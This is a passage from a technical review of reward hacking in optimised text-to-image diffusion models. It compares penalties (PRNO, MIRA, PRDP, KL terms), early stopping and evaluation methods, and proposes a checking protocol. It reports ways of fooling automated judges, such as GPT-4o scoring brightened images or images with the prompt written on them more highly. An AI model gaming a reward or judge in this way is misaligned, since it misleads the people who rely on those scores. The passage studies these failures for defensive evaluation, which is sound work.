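| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |

(The paper's main results give ImageReward as 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT. These are probably copying errors, because the improvement printed for ReFL and the text about DRTune match the values in a later table, which appear here.)

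The training reward rose along with the held-out scores, so RSA-FT did more than slow the optimisation. But the results show little reward hacking to correct. Even without RSA-FT, seven of the eight held-out scores were higher than the unaltered model's. The exception was AlignProp's PickScore, which fell from 20.55 to 20.21.

AlignProp also gained by far the most from RSA-FT, and some of that gain may have come from more stable training. The version tested backpropagates through a random number of steps, sometimes nearly all 50, which can make the gradients extremely large. Flattening could have helped with this even if the reward model had no spikes to exploit.

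On Stable Diffusion 3, the results look more like hacking, but the differences are small. ReFL and DRTune raised HPSv2.1 while lowering PickScore by 0.03 and 0.07. With RSA-FT, PickScore was almost exactly the same as the unaltered model's. The researchers also ran a human preference study, but they treat it as supporting evidence because it had only 17 participants.

RSA-FT didn't always keep the images closer to the base model's, as measured by FID, a distance between two sets of images. It reduced the FID from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

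Flattening can remove a spike without correcting a broad flaw. In the invented example, using ρ = 0.03 lowers the score at the top of the spike from 1.5 to about 0.48. The broad slope only changes from x to x − 0.03, which has the same gradient. For brightness, the result is

lowest brightness within ρ = brightness − ρ/√n

Since ρ/√n is a constant, shifting the image would not affect the optimisation of brightness. Shifting the weights might, because the image doesn't depend on them linearly. The researchers tested neither brightness nor darkness.

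They also tested RSA-FT only with gradient-based methods and left policy gradients for future work. Their results support the idea that sharp gradients can be harmful, but don't show that a black-box method would have produced better images. If anything, the results suggest that a developer can reduce reward hacking while still using the gradient.

### Is black-box optimisation only slower?

Slower optimisation could explain much of the apparent safety of methods that don't use the reward's gradient. According to Clark and colleagues, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. If their 200-fold speedup refers to scored images, their fastest method needed fewer than 250 to reach the same score.

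Clark and colleagues' smaller runs lasted 2,000 updates with four images each, or 8,000 images. If their gradient-based method is 200 times as efficient as DDPO, DDPO would need 1.6 million images to optimise as strongly, 32 times the 50,000 in its own run. That ratio may not hold over so long a run, but comparing two models after the same number of images can still be misleading, since the gradient-based model may look worse only because it has been optimised more strongly.

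The gradient-based runs fit this explanation. Clark and colleagues saw the images improve at first and only later collapse into very similar high-scoring pictures. Stopping early would have avoided some of the damage without giving up the gradient.

Following the gradient also brought improvements that the reward didn't directly measure. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on PickScore, the model's held-out HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288. PickScore and HPSv2 build on the same version of CLIP, so they may share some errors. In another experiment, a model tuned on a combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the base model did less than half the time. But the tuned model also added detail when a prompt asked for a simple drawing, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

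Noise optimisation is also slower with an estimated gradient than with the true one. But Tang and colleagues report no held-out measure for their runs with estimated gradients, so their results can't show whether the slower method produces better images at the same score.

### No controlled comparison at equal reward or equal KL

A fair comparison would match the two kinds of method by reward, or by distance from the base model, and then ask people to judge the images. None of the studies discussed here sets out to do this. Tang and colleagues present pairs of images with almost equal brightness or darkness, but they used the gradient for both images in each pair.

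Zhai and colleagues' aesthetic results allow only a rough comparison. MIRA, which uses the gradient, and DDPO, which doesn't, had almost the same mean aesthetic score, and MIRA's CLIP score was about one point higher. But MIRA also penalises moving away from the base model, so the difference may not be due to the gradient at all. Diffusion-DPO, D3PO and best-of-50, none of which uses the gradient, differed by two points in CLIP score at similar aesthetic scores.

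Other experiments suggest that the objective matters at least as much as access to the gradient. *VARD* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that uses a value function to predict the final reward during generation. It compares versions with and without a KL penalty against ReFL and DRaFT-1, which backpropagates through only the last denoising step. Both versions raised the reward faster than the other methods, but the version with the penalty resisted hacking best, which suggests that the penalty was the main cause of the resistance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DRaFT-1, because the researchers fine-tuned the whole model instead of using LoRA, the more restricted tuning in the original method.

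A method can also use the gradient without simply maximising the reward. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) trains a model to sample images according to their reward, so lower-scoring images can still appear. The researchers report a better trade-off between training speed, variety and closeness to the base model.

Even with the same objective, the reward gradient can differ depending on how many denoising steps it is computed through. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through the last step was almost at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. A comparison with DDPO might therefore give different results depending on which gradient the researchers choose.

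Matching methods by KL divergence is harder than matching them by reward. DDPO's sampler adds noise at every step, so researchers can calculate how far each step's distribution has moved from the original model's. Clark and colleagues' sampler adds no noise after the start, so they approximate the KL divergence by the squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models' noise estimates at the last step. This approximation could miss changes made earlier in generation.

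Brightness would be a useful control when comparing black-box and gradient-based optimisation because its gradient is the same for every image. If black-box images still looked better than gradient-optimised images of equal brightness, sharp reward gradients couldn't be the reason.

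## How can a hacked score be told from a better image?

The most direct test is to show people an optimised image beside the base model's image for the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Automatic measures cost less and can each expose certain failures, but many share weaknesses with the reward they are meant to check. Zhai and colleagues used most of the available tests to compare their method, MIRA, with the noise-optimisation method DNO. Their results show that a test can easily measure something other than hacking.

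### Held-out reward models

If a generator optimised for one predictor of human liking also scores higher on another, the improvement looks real. This is convincing only if the two predictors make different mistakes. Suppose each score equals people's liking plus an error, the two errors have the same spread, and their correlation is ρ. If optimisation raises the reward's error by 2 points and leaves people's liking unchanged, then on average

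change in held-out score = 2ρ

A held-out score stays flat when the model hacks the training reward, and so reveals the hack, if the two scorers' errors are unrelated. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the held-out score rises by 1.2 points and the hack looks like a real improvement in the images.

Predictors can make related errors because they share a network, as HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic score share CLIP. If CLIP produces nearly the same numbers for a normal tennis racket and a bent one, a predictor that uses those numbers can't easily distinguish the two rackets. When Hong and colleagues used HPS as the reward, the aesthetic score rose, and a developer who checked only that score would have missed the errors in the objects. But PickScore showed no consistent upward trend in that run, so a shared network doesn't guarantee that two scores will rise together.

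Predictors can also share a bias through their training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the training sets for HPS and ImageReward both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different network from CLIP, yet optimising for either reward strongly shifted the people in images towards White. Both predictors also generally ranked White people highest when scoring existing images. ImageReward would therefore be a poor check for this bias in a model optimised for HPS. PickScore, which starts from CLIP but learned from a different collection of prompts and choices, did not cause this shift. This suggests that training data can matter as much as the network, although the ratings also came from different people.

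Two measures can overlap because they assess the same property. For example, UnifiedReward's rating for prompt match and the object-detector reward both give credit for the requested objects. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore combined the reward with only UnifiedReward's coherence and style ratings to produce a "corrected score" for this task.

A fall in a held-out score is usually more informative than a rise. Errors that HPSv2 shares with the aesthetic scorer would tend to raise both scores, so they can't easily explain why HPSv2 fell when Hwang, Kim and Sung optimised the aesthetic score without a noise penalty.

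### CLIP score and distance from the base model

The CLIP score can show that the subject has disappeared, as in the "fly" image with no fly. It is much less useful for detecting oversaturated colours or a fifth leg, because the image may still match the prompt. When the reward is the aesthetic score, the CLIP score can fall even though the subject is still present, since both can use the same CLIP network. A moderate fall is a reason to look at the images, but doesn't prove that the subject is missing.

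Another approach is to measure how far a set of optimised images has moved from the base model's images. Zhai and colleagues used CMMD, a distance that Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed for comparing generated images with real ones. With x and x′ standing for CLIP's lists of numbers for different images from one set, and y and y′ for those from the other,

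CMMD = 1000 × [ average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y) ]

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 200 )

The function k equals 1 when two lists are identical and falls as the distance between them grows. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel and CMMD is about zero. The factor of 1000 only makes the values easier to read.

Jayasumana and colleagues compared a full version of the image generator Muse with a version that they stopped early to reduce its quality. The full version had a CMMD distance of 0.721 from real images, compared with 0.951 for the early-stopped version. Human raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons, but FID, the older distance measure, rated the early-stopped version as better.

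Zhai and colleagues used CMMD to measure distance from 900 images generated by the unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. The CMMD was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. Because the reference set contained these images instead of real ones, CMMD here measures change from the base model rather than image quality, and a set of much better images would also score above zero.

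The formula makes this limitation more precise. CLIP's lists usually have length 1, and the small values above suggest that they do here. The distances in k are then so small that k is almost a straight line, and the formula reduces to

CMMD ≈ 10 · ‖mean of x − mean of y‖²

The average of DNO's lists was therefore about 2.1 times as far from the base model's as MIRA's was, because √(0.281/0.063) = 2.1. The aesthetic score is itself a linear function of CLIP's list, with weights w. If both measures use the same CLIP network, raising the mean aesthetic score by Δr requires

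CMMD ≥ 10 · (Δr/|w|)²

In the aesthetic experiment, DNO raised the mean score about 13 times as much as MIRA did, so its minimum possible CMMD is about 170 times MIRA's. Jayasumana and colleagues use a higher-resolution version of the same CLIP model, so this bound is only approximate. If the CMMD figures were computed on images from this experiment, part of DNO's larger CMMD is due to its stronger optimisation of the reward.

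CMMD also depends on what CLIP can distinguish. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated medical images, argues that CLIP lacks the specialist knowledge to assess anatomy and disease. The same problem could affect any prompt whose important details CLIP represents badly.

Zhai and colleagues' other distance measure, estimated KL divergence, is weaker evidence. It grew during optimisation with DNO and stayed near zero with MIRA, but MIRA's objective penalises this estimate, so the measure isn't held out. The low values show that the penalty worked, and human judgements are still needed to show that the images improved.

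### Loss of variety

A high average score can hide a model that produces nearly the same picture every time. To detect this, one can generate several images per prompt from different starting noise, and compare their CLIP lists:

variety = average of [ 1 − cos(u_i, u_j) ] over pairs of images for the same prompt

A diversity score is only meaningful when compared with the base model's score for the same prompt, because "a blank wall" leaves less room for variety than "a street market".

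CMMD can miss this loss. Suppose two images of the same animal from the base model have an average cosine similarity of 0.85, and a tuned model always returns one ordinary image for each of the 45 prompts. The averages over all prompts would hardly change, and CMMD would be only about 10 × 0.15/45 = 0.03, half of MIRA's value.

Images for different prompts can also become more alike. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on human-preference rewards often led to recurring styles, colours or visual templates, while training on rewards with a checkable answer more often removed or simplified the background. Comparing images across prompts would help detect these patterns, although a consistent style may be intentional.

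An overall measure of variety can miss changes that matter to users, such as people in the images becoming White while their clothes and surroundings stay varied. A developer therefore also needs to count how often different skin tones, ages, settings and other attributes appear when the prompt doesn't specify them.

### Zhai and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o

Multimodal language models can give a more detailed comparison of two images than a single score, but their answers depend on the instructions. Zhai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text prompt and the reward criterion, and asked it to choose the image that maximised the reward without compromising adherence to the prompt. As lower-priority guidelines, they told it to favour soft, natural lighting and realistic images, and to avoid vibrant colours, oversaturation and completely white or black images, unless explicitly required.

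These guidelines describe several of DNO's typical failures. Many users would agree with them, but judging images by these guidelines partly determines the result in advance. If GPT-4o follows them, it will prefer MIRA's images to DNO's saturated ones even when a particular user would have liked the stronger colours.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method named first in each column heading.

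| Reward | DNO against base model | MIRA against base model | MIRA against DNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 75.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| Darkness | 66.7% | 88.9% | 64.4% |
| Aesthetic score | 42.2% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The last column averages five random seeds. The other comparisons used 45 prompts, so if the true rate were 50%, the measured rate would typically differ from it by about 7.5 percentage points by chance. Neither aesthetic result against the base model is therefore clearly different from 50%. MIRA's 60.0% is 27 wins, only two more than best-of-50.

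The brightness and darkness results are surprising because, for most prompts, GPT-4o chose DNO's nearly white or nearly black images over ordinary pictures of animals, despite the guideline against white and black images. It seems to have given the reward criterion much more weight than realism and, unless faint animals remained visible, probably more than adherence to the prompt. It may also have treated a request for brightness or darkness as explicitly requiring a white or black image.

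Fidelity appears to matter more when both images satisfy the reward. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, although they were slightly less bright when optimised for brightness and slightly less dark when optimised for darkness. This is consistent with GPT-4o first rejecting an image whose reward is obviously lower, and comparing the animals only if the rewards are close. For brightness, the three win rates also fit a single scale of appeal. The odds were 3.1 to 1 that DNO would beat the base model and 3.5 to 1 that MIRA would beat DNO. Multiplying these odds gives MIRA a predicted win rate of 91.5% against the base model, almost exactly the reported rate.

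GPT-4o could identify the brighter of two images by looking at them, but it could not see that the LAION aesthetic predictor had scored one at 9 and the other at 5. For aesthetics, it had to rely on its own assessment of attractiveness and on guidelines that discouraged saturated colours. The aesthetic comparison therefore comes closer to testing whether the image improved, whereas the brightness comparison largely confirms that the image became brighter. Asking GPT-4o the same question without the reward criterion would show how much each result depended on that criterion.

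### Weaknesses of automated judges

A general preference for bright images probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices in the animal experiment. The instruction to consider brightness is a more likely reason. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) altered existing images without changing what they showed, then asked vision-language models to rate how well the images matched their prompts. Brightening the images raised GPT-4o's average score by 13.7% for indoor scenes but only 0.6% for animals.

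Writing the prompt on the image had a larger effect, raising GPT-4o's average score by 7.5% for animals and 44.1% for indoor scenes, and more than doubling LLaVA-1.5's score for animals. Such a judge could therefore reward a model for writing a number above the turtles, as the model trained with DDPO learned to do. When Hwang, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, brightening still raised its scores by 6.2%, compared with 5.9% under the standard instructions.

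A judge can also be good at finding one kind of failure and bad at another. In *MJ-Bench* (2024), a set of image pairs for testing judges, GPT-4o chose the better match to the prompt in about 62% of pairs and the image without artefacts in about 98%, where random guessing would get 50%. These results are a reason to check separately how well a judge assesses whether an image matches its prompt, although a missing animal may be easier to notice than the mismatches in this test.

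### What the human studies show

MIRA's win rate of 80.3% against DNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5 came from 100 volunteers. Zhai and colleagues limited the study to 50 images, showed each pair in random order and let the participants decide how to weigh faithfulness against aesthetics. The instructions didn't mention saturation or soft lighting, so GPT-4o's rubric can't explain this result.

On the larger model SDXL, MIRA's win rate against DNO was only 55.8%. The Stable Diffusion v1.5 study used simple animal prompts and the aesthetic score, while the SDXL study used more complex prompts and HPSv2, so this result doesn't show that DNO works better on SDXL. In a third study, on SDXL-Turbo, people preferred MIRA to ReNO, another noise-optimisation method, in 63.4% of comparisons.

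A tie counts as half a win for each method, so a win rate of 55.8% could mean that MIRA won about 36% of comparisons, DNO won about 24% and 40% were ties. It could also mean that there were no ties and opinions were almost evenly divided. The share of ties is worth reporting because these two results have different implications for a developer.

Adding participants can't fully compensate for a small set of images. Suppose each participant saw 50 pairs, and the share of people who preferred MIRA varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error from the choice of pairs would be 30/√50, or about 4 points, however many people took part. The SDXL result would then be compatible with no overall preference, but the result on Stable Diffusion v1.5 would remain clear.

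None of these studies compared MIRA with the base model, so they can show that people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, but not that MIRA improved on an ordinary image. The methods also stopped at very different rewards in the aesthetic experiment. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO reached about MIRA's final score after one minute, and a DNO image from that point might have done much better in the comparison.

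*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training with a KL penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but that at comparable rewards the images showed similar hacking with and without the penalty. This supports comparing images at equal reward, because after the same amount of training the model with the penalty would have looked safer than it was.

### Is a reward that grows with compute a sign of hacking?

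Zhai and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the number of optimisation rounds fixed. DNO's aesthetic score rose and MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They interpret DNO's rise, compared with MIRA's result, as a sign of hacking.

The curve alone can't show whether a score has been hacked, because a better optimiser would produce the same pattern. Even if the reward measured people's liking perfectly, more compute would find higher-scoring images, and those images would be better. Best-of-N is a small example, because its mean aesthetic score also rises with the number of draws, although every image is an ordinary sample from the base model. In DNO, each added step also brings more noise to adjust, so the score should rise with the number of steps in any case.

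MIRA's flat curve is just as ambiguous. The penalty in MIRA may prevent damage to the image, but it may also prevent useful improvements. A method that did not use the reward would have a flat curve too. The human preferences and the missing fly are better evidence that DNO hacked the aesthetic score.

A more informative experiment would have people compare images from successive compute budgets. If they prefer the later images as the reward rises, the extra compute is improving the images, but if their preference falls while the reward keeps rising, the optimiser has started to hack the reward.

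### A protocol for checking an optimised generator

1. **Write down the goal before optimising.** List what the reward omits, such as the prompt, realism and variety, and decide which changes of style are welcome.
2. **Save images at several reward levels.** Include the base model's image for each prompt, and best-of-N images as a control. Compare methods at equal reward where their ranges overlap.
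3. **Inspect individual images and pairs.** *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes failures that are visible in a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested, from drift that requires comparison with the base model's image for the same prompt. Check for both.
4. **Choose held-out measures with different origins.** Use at least two whose networks and training data differ from the reward's, and include one that checks the prompt. Investigate any clear fall, but don't treat a rise as sufficient evidence of improvement.
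5. **Measure variety within each prompt.** Twenty images for each of a few dozen prompts is a reasonable start. Count important attributes as well as measuring distances between images.
6. **Test the automated judge first.** Give it pairs containing blank images, images with the prompt written on them and brightened copies of ordinary images. Reverse the order of each pair, and run the comparison with and without the reward criterion. Don't rely on a judge that prefers the blank image.
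7. **Ask people to compare the images blind.** Use random order, include the base model, and ask separately about the prompt, realism and overall preference. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, similarly separate attributes such as aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy and the presence of requested objects. With one judgement on each of 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for 45 prompts.
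8. **Plot human preference against the reward.** Look for the reward level at which preference stops rising, and check the images on either side of it for the failures listed at the start.

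## What reduces reward hacking, and what does it cost?

Penalties that keep the noise or the model close to normal reduce reward hacking, as do stopping early and rewarding something the original score left out. These remedies usually lower the score. In the clearest fine-tuning experiment, a model lost about half of its gain in aesthetic score before two held-out measures returned to the base model's level. It is less clear how often a penalty works better than stopping early, because few experiments compare the two at the same reward.

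### Keeping the noise typical

Tang and colleagues penalise noise that random sampling would almost never produce. Their method, probability-regularised noise optimisation (PRNO), adds the logarithms of their two probability bounds to the reward:

maximise over z: r(M_θ(z)) + γ · average over Π of [ log p_1(Πz) + log p_2(Πz) ]

Here Π is a random reordering of the numbers in z, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. As before, p_1 tests the average of the noise, and p_2 tests its variance and correlations. The penalty averages over reorderings because an average changes more smoothly during optimisation than the lowest bound, which the indicator P(z) uses.

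The penalty is strict about some changes. Take the earlier example of noise with 65,536 numbers that average zero. Adding δ to every number costs

γ · (16,384 δ² − 0.69)

whenever this is above zero. With γ at 1, a shift of 0.005 is free, a shift of 0.01 costs about 0.9 and a shift of 0.05 costs about 40. Brightness only runs from −1 to 1, so no gain in brightness could pay for the last of these.

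With γ at 1, the penalty slightly slowed the optimisation of brightness and darkness, but the images had higher CLIP scores throughout the run. Stopping the unpenalised run early could not fully reproduce this benefit. The pairs of rabbits and chickens described earlier are consistent with this. For the aesthetic score, where Tang and colleagues set γ to 0.1, the penalty had almost no downside.

They also varied the settings for the darkness reward. Cutting the noise into pieces of two or ten numbers worked better than pieces of one or 100. The number of reorderings hardly mattered once it was large enough. A higher γ reduced hacking but slowed the optimisation. They recommend tuning γ on a few samples for each reward and type of prompt, which adds some work for every new reward.

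Because the penalty averages over reorderings of z, it depends only on which numbers z contains, not on where they are. An optimiser could therefore arrange an ordinary collection of numbers so that the larger ones fall where they brighten the image most, without increasing the penalty. This may partly explain why Zhai and colleagues got nearly white images from DNO with the penalty on. Hwang, Kim and Sung's penalty also removes regular patterns, which prevents some of these arrangements.

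### MIRA's penalty on the image

Zhai and colleagues argue that penalising the noise is not enough, and that a method has to restrict the images themselves. MIRA's loss compares the images that the optimised noise z can produce with those that the original noise z_0 can produce:

loss = −r(x_0, c) + β · KL( p(x_0 | z, c) ‖ p(x_0 | z_0, c) )

Nobody can compute this KL divergence for real images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in three steps:

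1. They use the KL divergence between whole sequences of noisy arrays instead. This is at least as large as the one between finished images, because each sequence includes its image.
2. Every denoising step draws from a bell curve with centre μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a sequence is therefore −½ Σ_t ‖x_t − μ_t‖² / σ_t².
3. The slope of the log-probability at each step, s_t, has length ‖x_t − μ_t‖ / σ_t². Each term in the sum therefore equals σ_t² ‖s_t‖².

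With the factor of ½ absorbed into β, the loss becomes

loss = −r(x_0, c) + β (S_0 − S), with S = Σ_t σ_t² ‖s(x_t | z, c)‖²

The algorithm computes S_0 once from the original noise. Then, in each of 50 rounds, it generates an image from z, computes S and the reward, and updates z.

Zhai and colleagues varied β while optimising for darkness with five random seeds. Increasing β lowered the reward and raised the CLIP score. Low values allowed hacking, and high values changed the images too little. They chose 0.2 for the aesthetic score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, 0.8 for darkness and 1 for brightness, so MIRA, like PRNO, needs tuning for each reward.

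### Does MIRA's penalty measure what it should?

Part of the case for MIRA wrongly describes PRNO as limiting how much the noise changes. Zhai and colleagues' proof that nearby noise vectors can give very different images is an objection to penalising large changes, but PRNO only requires the noise to be typical, and its formula doesn't contain z_0. In the example above, where the noise has a length of 256, replacing z_0 with a fresh random draw would move it a distance of about 362, and the penalty would normally stay about the same.

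MIRA's own KL term has a more basic problem, which is that it can't distinguish small changes to an image from large ones. In the experiments, Zhai and colleagues optimise z, which contains the starting noise and all the noise that the sampler adds later. Each z therefore produces exactly one image, and p(x_0 | z, c) puts all its probability on that image. The KL divergence between two such distributions is zero if the images are identical and infinite otherwise, so it is infinite whether one pixel becomes slightly lighter or the whole image becomes a blank rectangle.

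The KL term does make sense if only the starting noise is fixed, because the noise added later still varies. But the divergence between sequences then has a very simple form. After the first denoising step, both sequences follow the same rules, so all the later terms cancel and leave

KL between sequences = ‖μ(z) − μ(z_0)‖² / (2σ_T²)

where μ(z) is the centre of the bell curve for the first step. This compares two arrays that are still almost entirely noise. In the simplified generator that Zhai and colleagues use for their proof, which multiplies by θ and adds noise at each step, it becomes

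θ² (z − z_0)² / (2σ²)

In this case, the penalty meant for images is the squared distance between the noise vectors times a constant. With θ = 2, σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, it gives 0.02 nats, close to the 0.015 nats between the final values. The constant is useful because it makes the penalty stricter when the generator is more sensitive to its noise.

The final loss is further from the original idea, because S contains nothing about the original image and the constant S_0 has no effect on the update. If the program computes s using the slope from the third step of the derivation, σ_t² ‖s_t‖² is exactly the squared length of the noise added at step t. Reducing the loss would then mean making this noise longer, although typical noise has an almost fixed length. If the program uses the diffusion network's own estimate of the slope instead, S depends on the size of the network's noise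 estimates. It isn't obvious why increasing either quantity should keep a white cat in the picture.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the need for formal analysis of how closely S_0 − S matches the true divergence. Without it, the derivation can't establish that MIRA works by keeping the images close to the base model's distribution. Their images are still evidence that MIRA preserves subjects better than DNO did in the same number of rounds.

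### What MIRA gives up

MIRA's restraint substantially lowers its scores when the reward is learned. The table gives mean scores on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with each method optimising or selecting for the reward in that row. MIRA and DNO took about five minutes per image, and best-of-50 took 1.64 minutes.

| Reward | Base model | MIRA | Best-of-50 | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.37 | 5.65 | 6.11 | 9.04 |
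| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| PickScore | 20.39 | 21.16 | 21.37 | 25.57 |

Best-of-50 beat MIRA on all three rewards in a third of the time, using only ordinary images from the base model. MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28. If scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.33, as estimated earlier, choosing the best of three images would raise it as much in about six seconds.

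Zhai and colleagues got weak HPSv2 results from both noise-optimisation methods. InitNO, which doesn't optimise HPSv2, scored 0.286. Tang and colleagues reached 0.324 with penalised noise optimisation, also in five minutes, so Zhai and colleagues' settings may not have suited this reward.

Brightness gives the opposite result. MIRA reached 0.805 and best-of-50 only 0.105, because random sampling almost never produces such bright images. Noise optimisation is therefore most useful when the goal lies far outside what the base model normally produces. If the goal is a somewhat more attractive picture, sampling a few dozen images and keeping the best is faster and safer.

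Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with other methods at equal running time. FK Steering, DAS and CoDe develop several candidate images and favour the promising ones during generation. DAS (diffusion alignment as sampling) aims to draw images from the KL optimum instead of searching for the highest reward. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to the other method's. MIRA needed 8.97 GB of memory.

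| MIRA against | Aesthetic score | Brightness | Darkness | Memory of the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering, 16 candidates | 57.8% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 20.55 GB |
| DAS, 8 candidates | 37.8% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 23.90 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 55.6% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 24.51 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53.3% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 2.63 GB |

MIRA won 17 of 45 comparisons with DAS on the aesthetic score. DAS is probably better here, but there were too few prompts to be sure. None of the other aesthetic win rates is clearly different from 50%. MIRA had won 62% of comparisons with best-of-50 when given its full five minutes, so some of that advantage seems to have come from extra computing time.

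GPT-4o's instructions also discouraged vivid colours, which could favour a cautious method. Even so, MIRA shows no clear advantage over plain sampling on the aesthetic score when both run for the same time, although it does much better on brightness and darkness.

### A KL penalty in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner use of KL divergence, because the model still starts from random noise and produces a distribution of images. *PRDP* (proximal reward difference prediction; Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add a KL penalty when the reward is a black box. The method trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two of its own images.

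The method starts from the KL optimum derived earlier, but applies it to the whole path of noisy arrays. For the optimal model, the logarithm of a path's new probability divided by its old one equals r/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. As in MIRA-DPO, subtracting the values for two images with the same prompt removes the constant. PRDP therefore minimises

loss = [ (ℓ_a − ℓ_b) − (r_a − r_b)/β ]², with ℓ = log( p_θ(path) / p_0(path) )

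The model can compute both log-ratios from the Gaussian distributions at each denoising step, so the only other inputs the loss needs are the two images' reward scores. Deng and colleagues prove that the loss is zero for every pair only if the model is the KL optimum. The loss uses the size of the reward difference, whereas MIRA-DPO uses only which image scored higher. As in DDPO, clipping limits each round of updates. Without clipping, the images quickly turned into meaningless noise.

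The supplement to *PRDP* tests the penalty at increasing strengths by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4 for the aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts, for 250 rounds of 512 scored images each. The held-out measures are HPSv2 and PickScore, which both take the prompt into account. The last column gives the gain as a share of the gain under the weakest penalty.

| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Gain kept |
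|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 | – |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 | – |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 | 100% |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 | 74% |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 | 47% |

DDPO produced similar images regardless of the prompt, and so did PRDP with the weakest penalty. This is much clearer evidence than the shared artistic style in the original DDPO experiment that an aesthetic reward can make images for different prompts look similar. Neither method used the reward's gradient, so this is another case of severe hacking by black-box optimisation.

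With β at 1, the HPSv2 score recovered more than three quarters of its loss under the weakest penalty, and the PickScore was above the base model's. With β at 10, both held-out scores were slightly above the base model's, and the aesthetic score was almost two points higher. That looks like a real improvement on these measures, but the aesthetic score rose by less than half of the possible gain.

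A developer can't copy these values of β to another system. Under the earlier bell-curve formula, with a standard deviation of 0.33, β = 10 would raise the aesthetic score by about 0.01, but the model's score rose by 1.96. One reason is that *PRDP*'s published code averages log-probabilities over the 50 denoising steps, which makes the penalty at least 50 times weaker than in the formula. That would explain a gain of only about 0.5. The rest may come from further averaging in the code or from scores that don't follow the bell curve so far from the mean. In experiments with other rewards, the same researchers used a β of 0.00003 or less.

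A penalty doesn't always limit reward gains much. When Liu and colleagues used one with Flow-GRPO, the rewards from text-recognition models and object detectors still rose sharply.

### Does early stopping work as well?

Early stopping needs no new loss function. The developer saves the model at intervals and picks a version from before the images deteriorated, as Black and colleagues did by eye. This gives up any reward that further training would have added.

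*PRDP*'s sweep compares models after equal training, not at equal reward, so it doesn't show that a KL penalty is better than early stopping. A DDPO model stopped at an aesthetic score of 7.45 might also have had normal HPSv2 and PickScore values. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, a KL penalty made little difference at comparable rewards, but Tang and colleagues' noise penalty did better than early stopping.

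Both results are possible because a reward can often rise in several ways. Suppose the prompt is "black rabbit", and the reward is the brightness of the background plus that of the rabbit. In the base model's images, the background's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rabbit's has one of 0.01. The table compares two ways to raise the total by 0.2, assuming the two brightness values follow bell curves and vary independently.

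| Method | Change in background | Change in rabbit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.198 | 0.002 | 2.0 nats |
| Stop early, if training changes both equally fast | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.5 nats |

With a KL penalty, training brightens the background, which normally varies, and leaves the rabbit almost unchanged. Early stopping reaches the same reward but makes the rabbit ten standard deviations lighter than usual. The two methods would give the same result if training changed the background 100 times as fast as the rabbit. The outcome of early stopping therefore depends on which changes the optimiser makes first.

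When optimisation stops also matters. Fine-tuning stops at one point for all prompts, which may be too late for some and too early for others, whereas noise optimisation can stop separately for each image. If a developer uses a held-out measure to choose which version to keep, that measure is no longer an independent check, so the final comparison needs a different one.

### Following the gradient without running away from the base model

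KL penalties also work with methods that use the reward's gradient. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, fine-tune a model to maximise

average of [ r(x_0) − α · Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | x_t) ‖ p_0(· | x_t) ) ]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Both distributions at a given step are bell curves with the same width, so each KL term is just the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ_t².

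To train one denoising step, the method needs to know how promising the resulting array is. The ideal measure, called the soft Q-function, is

Q = α · log( average of exp(r(x_0)/α) )

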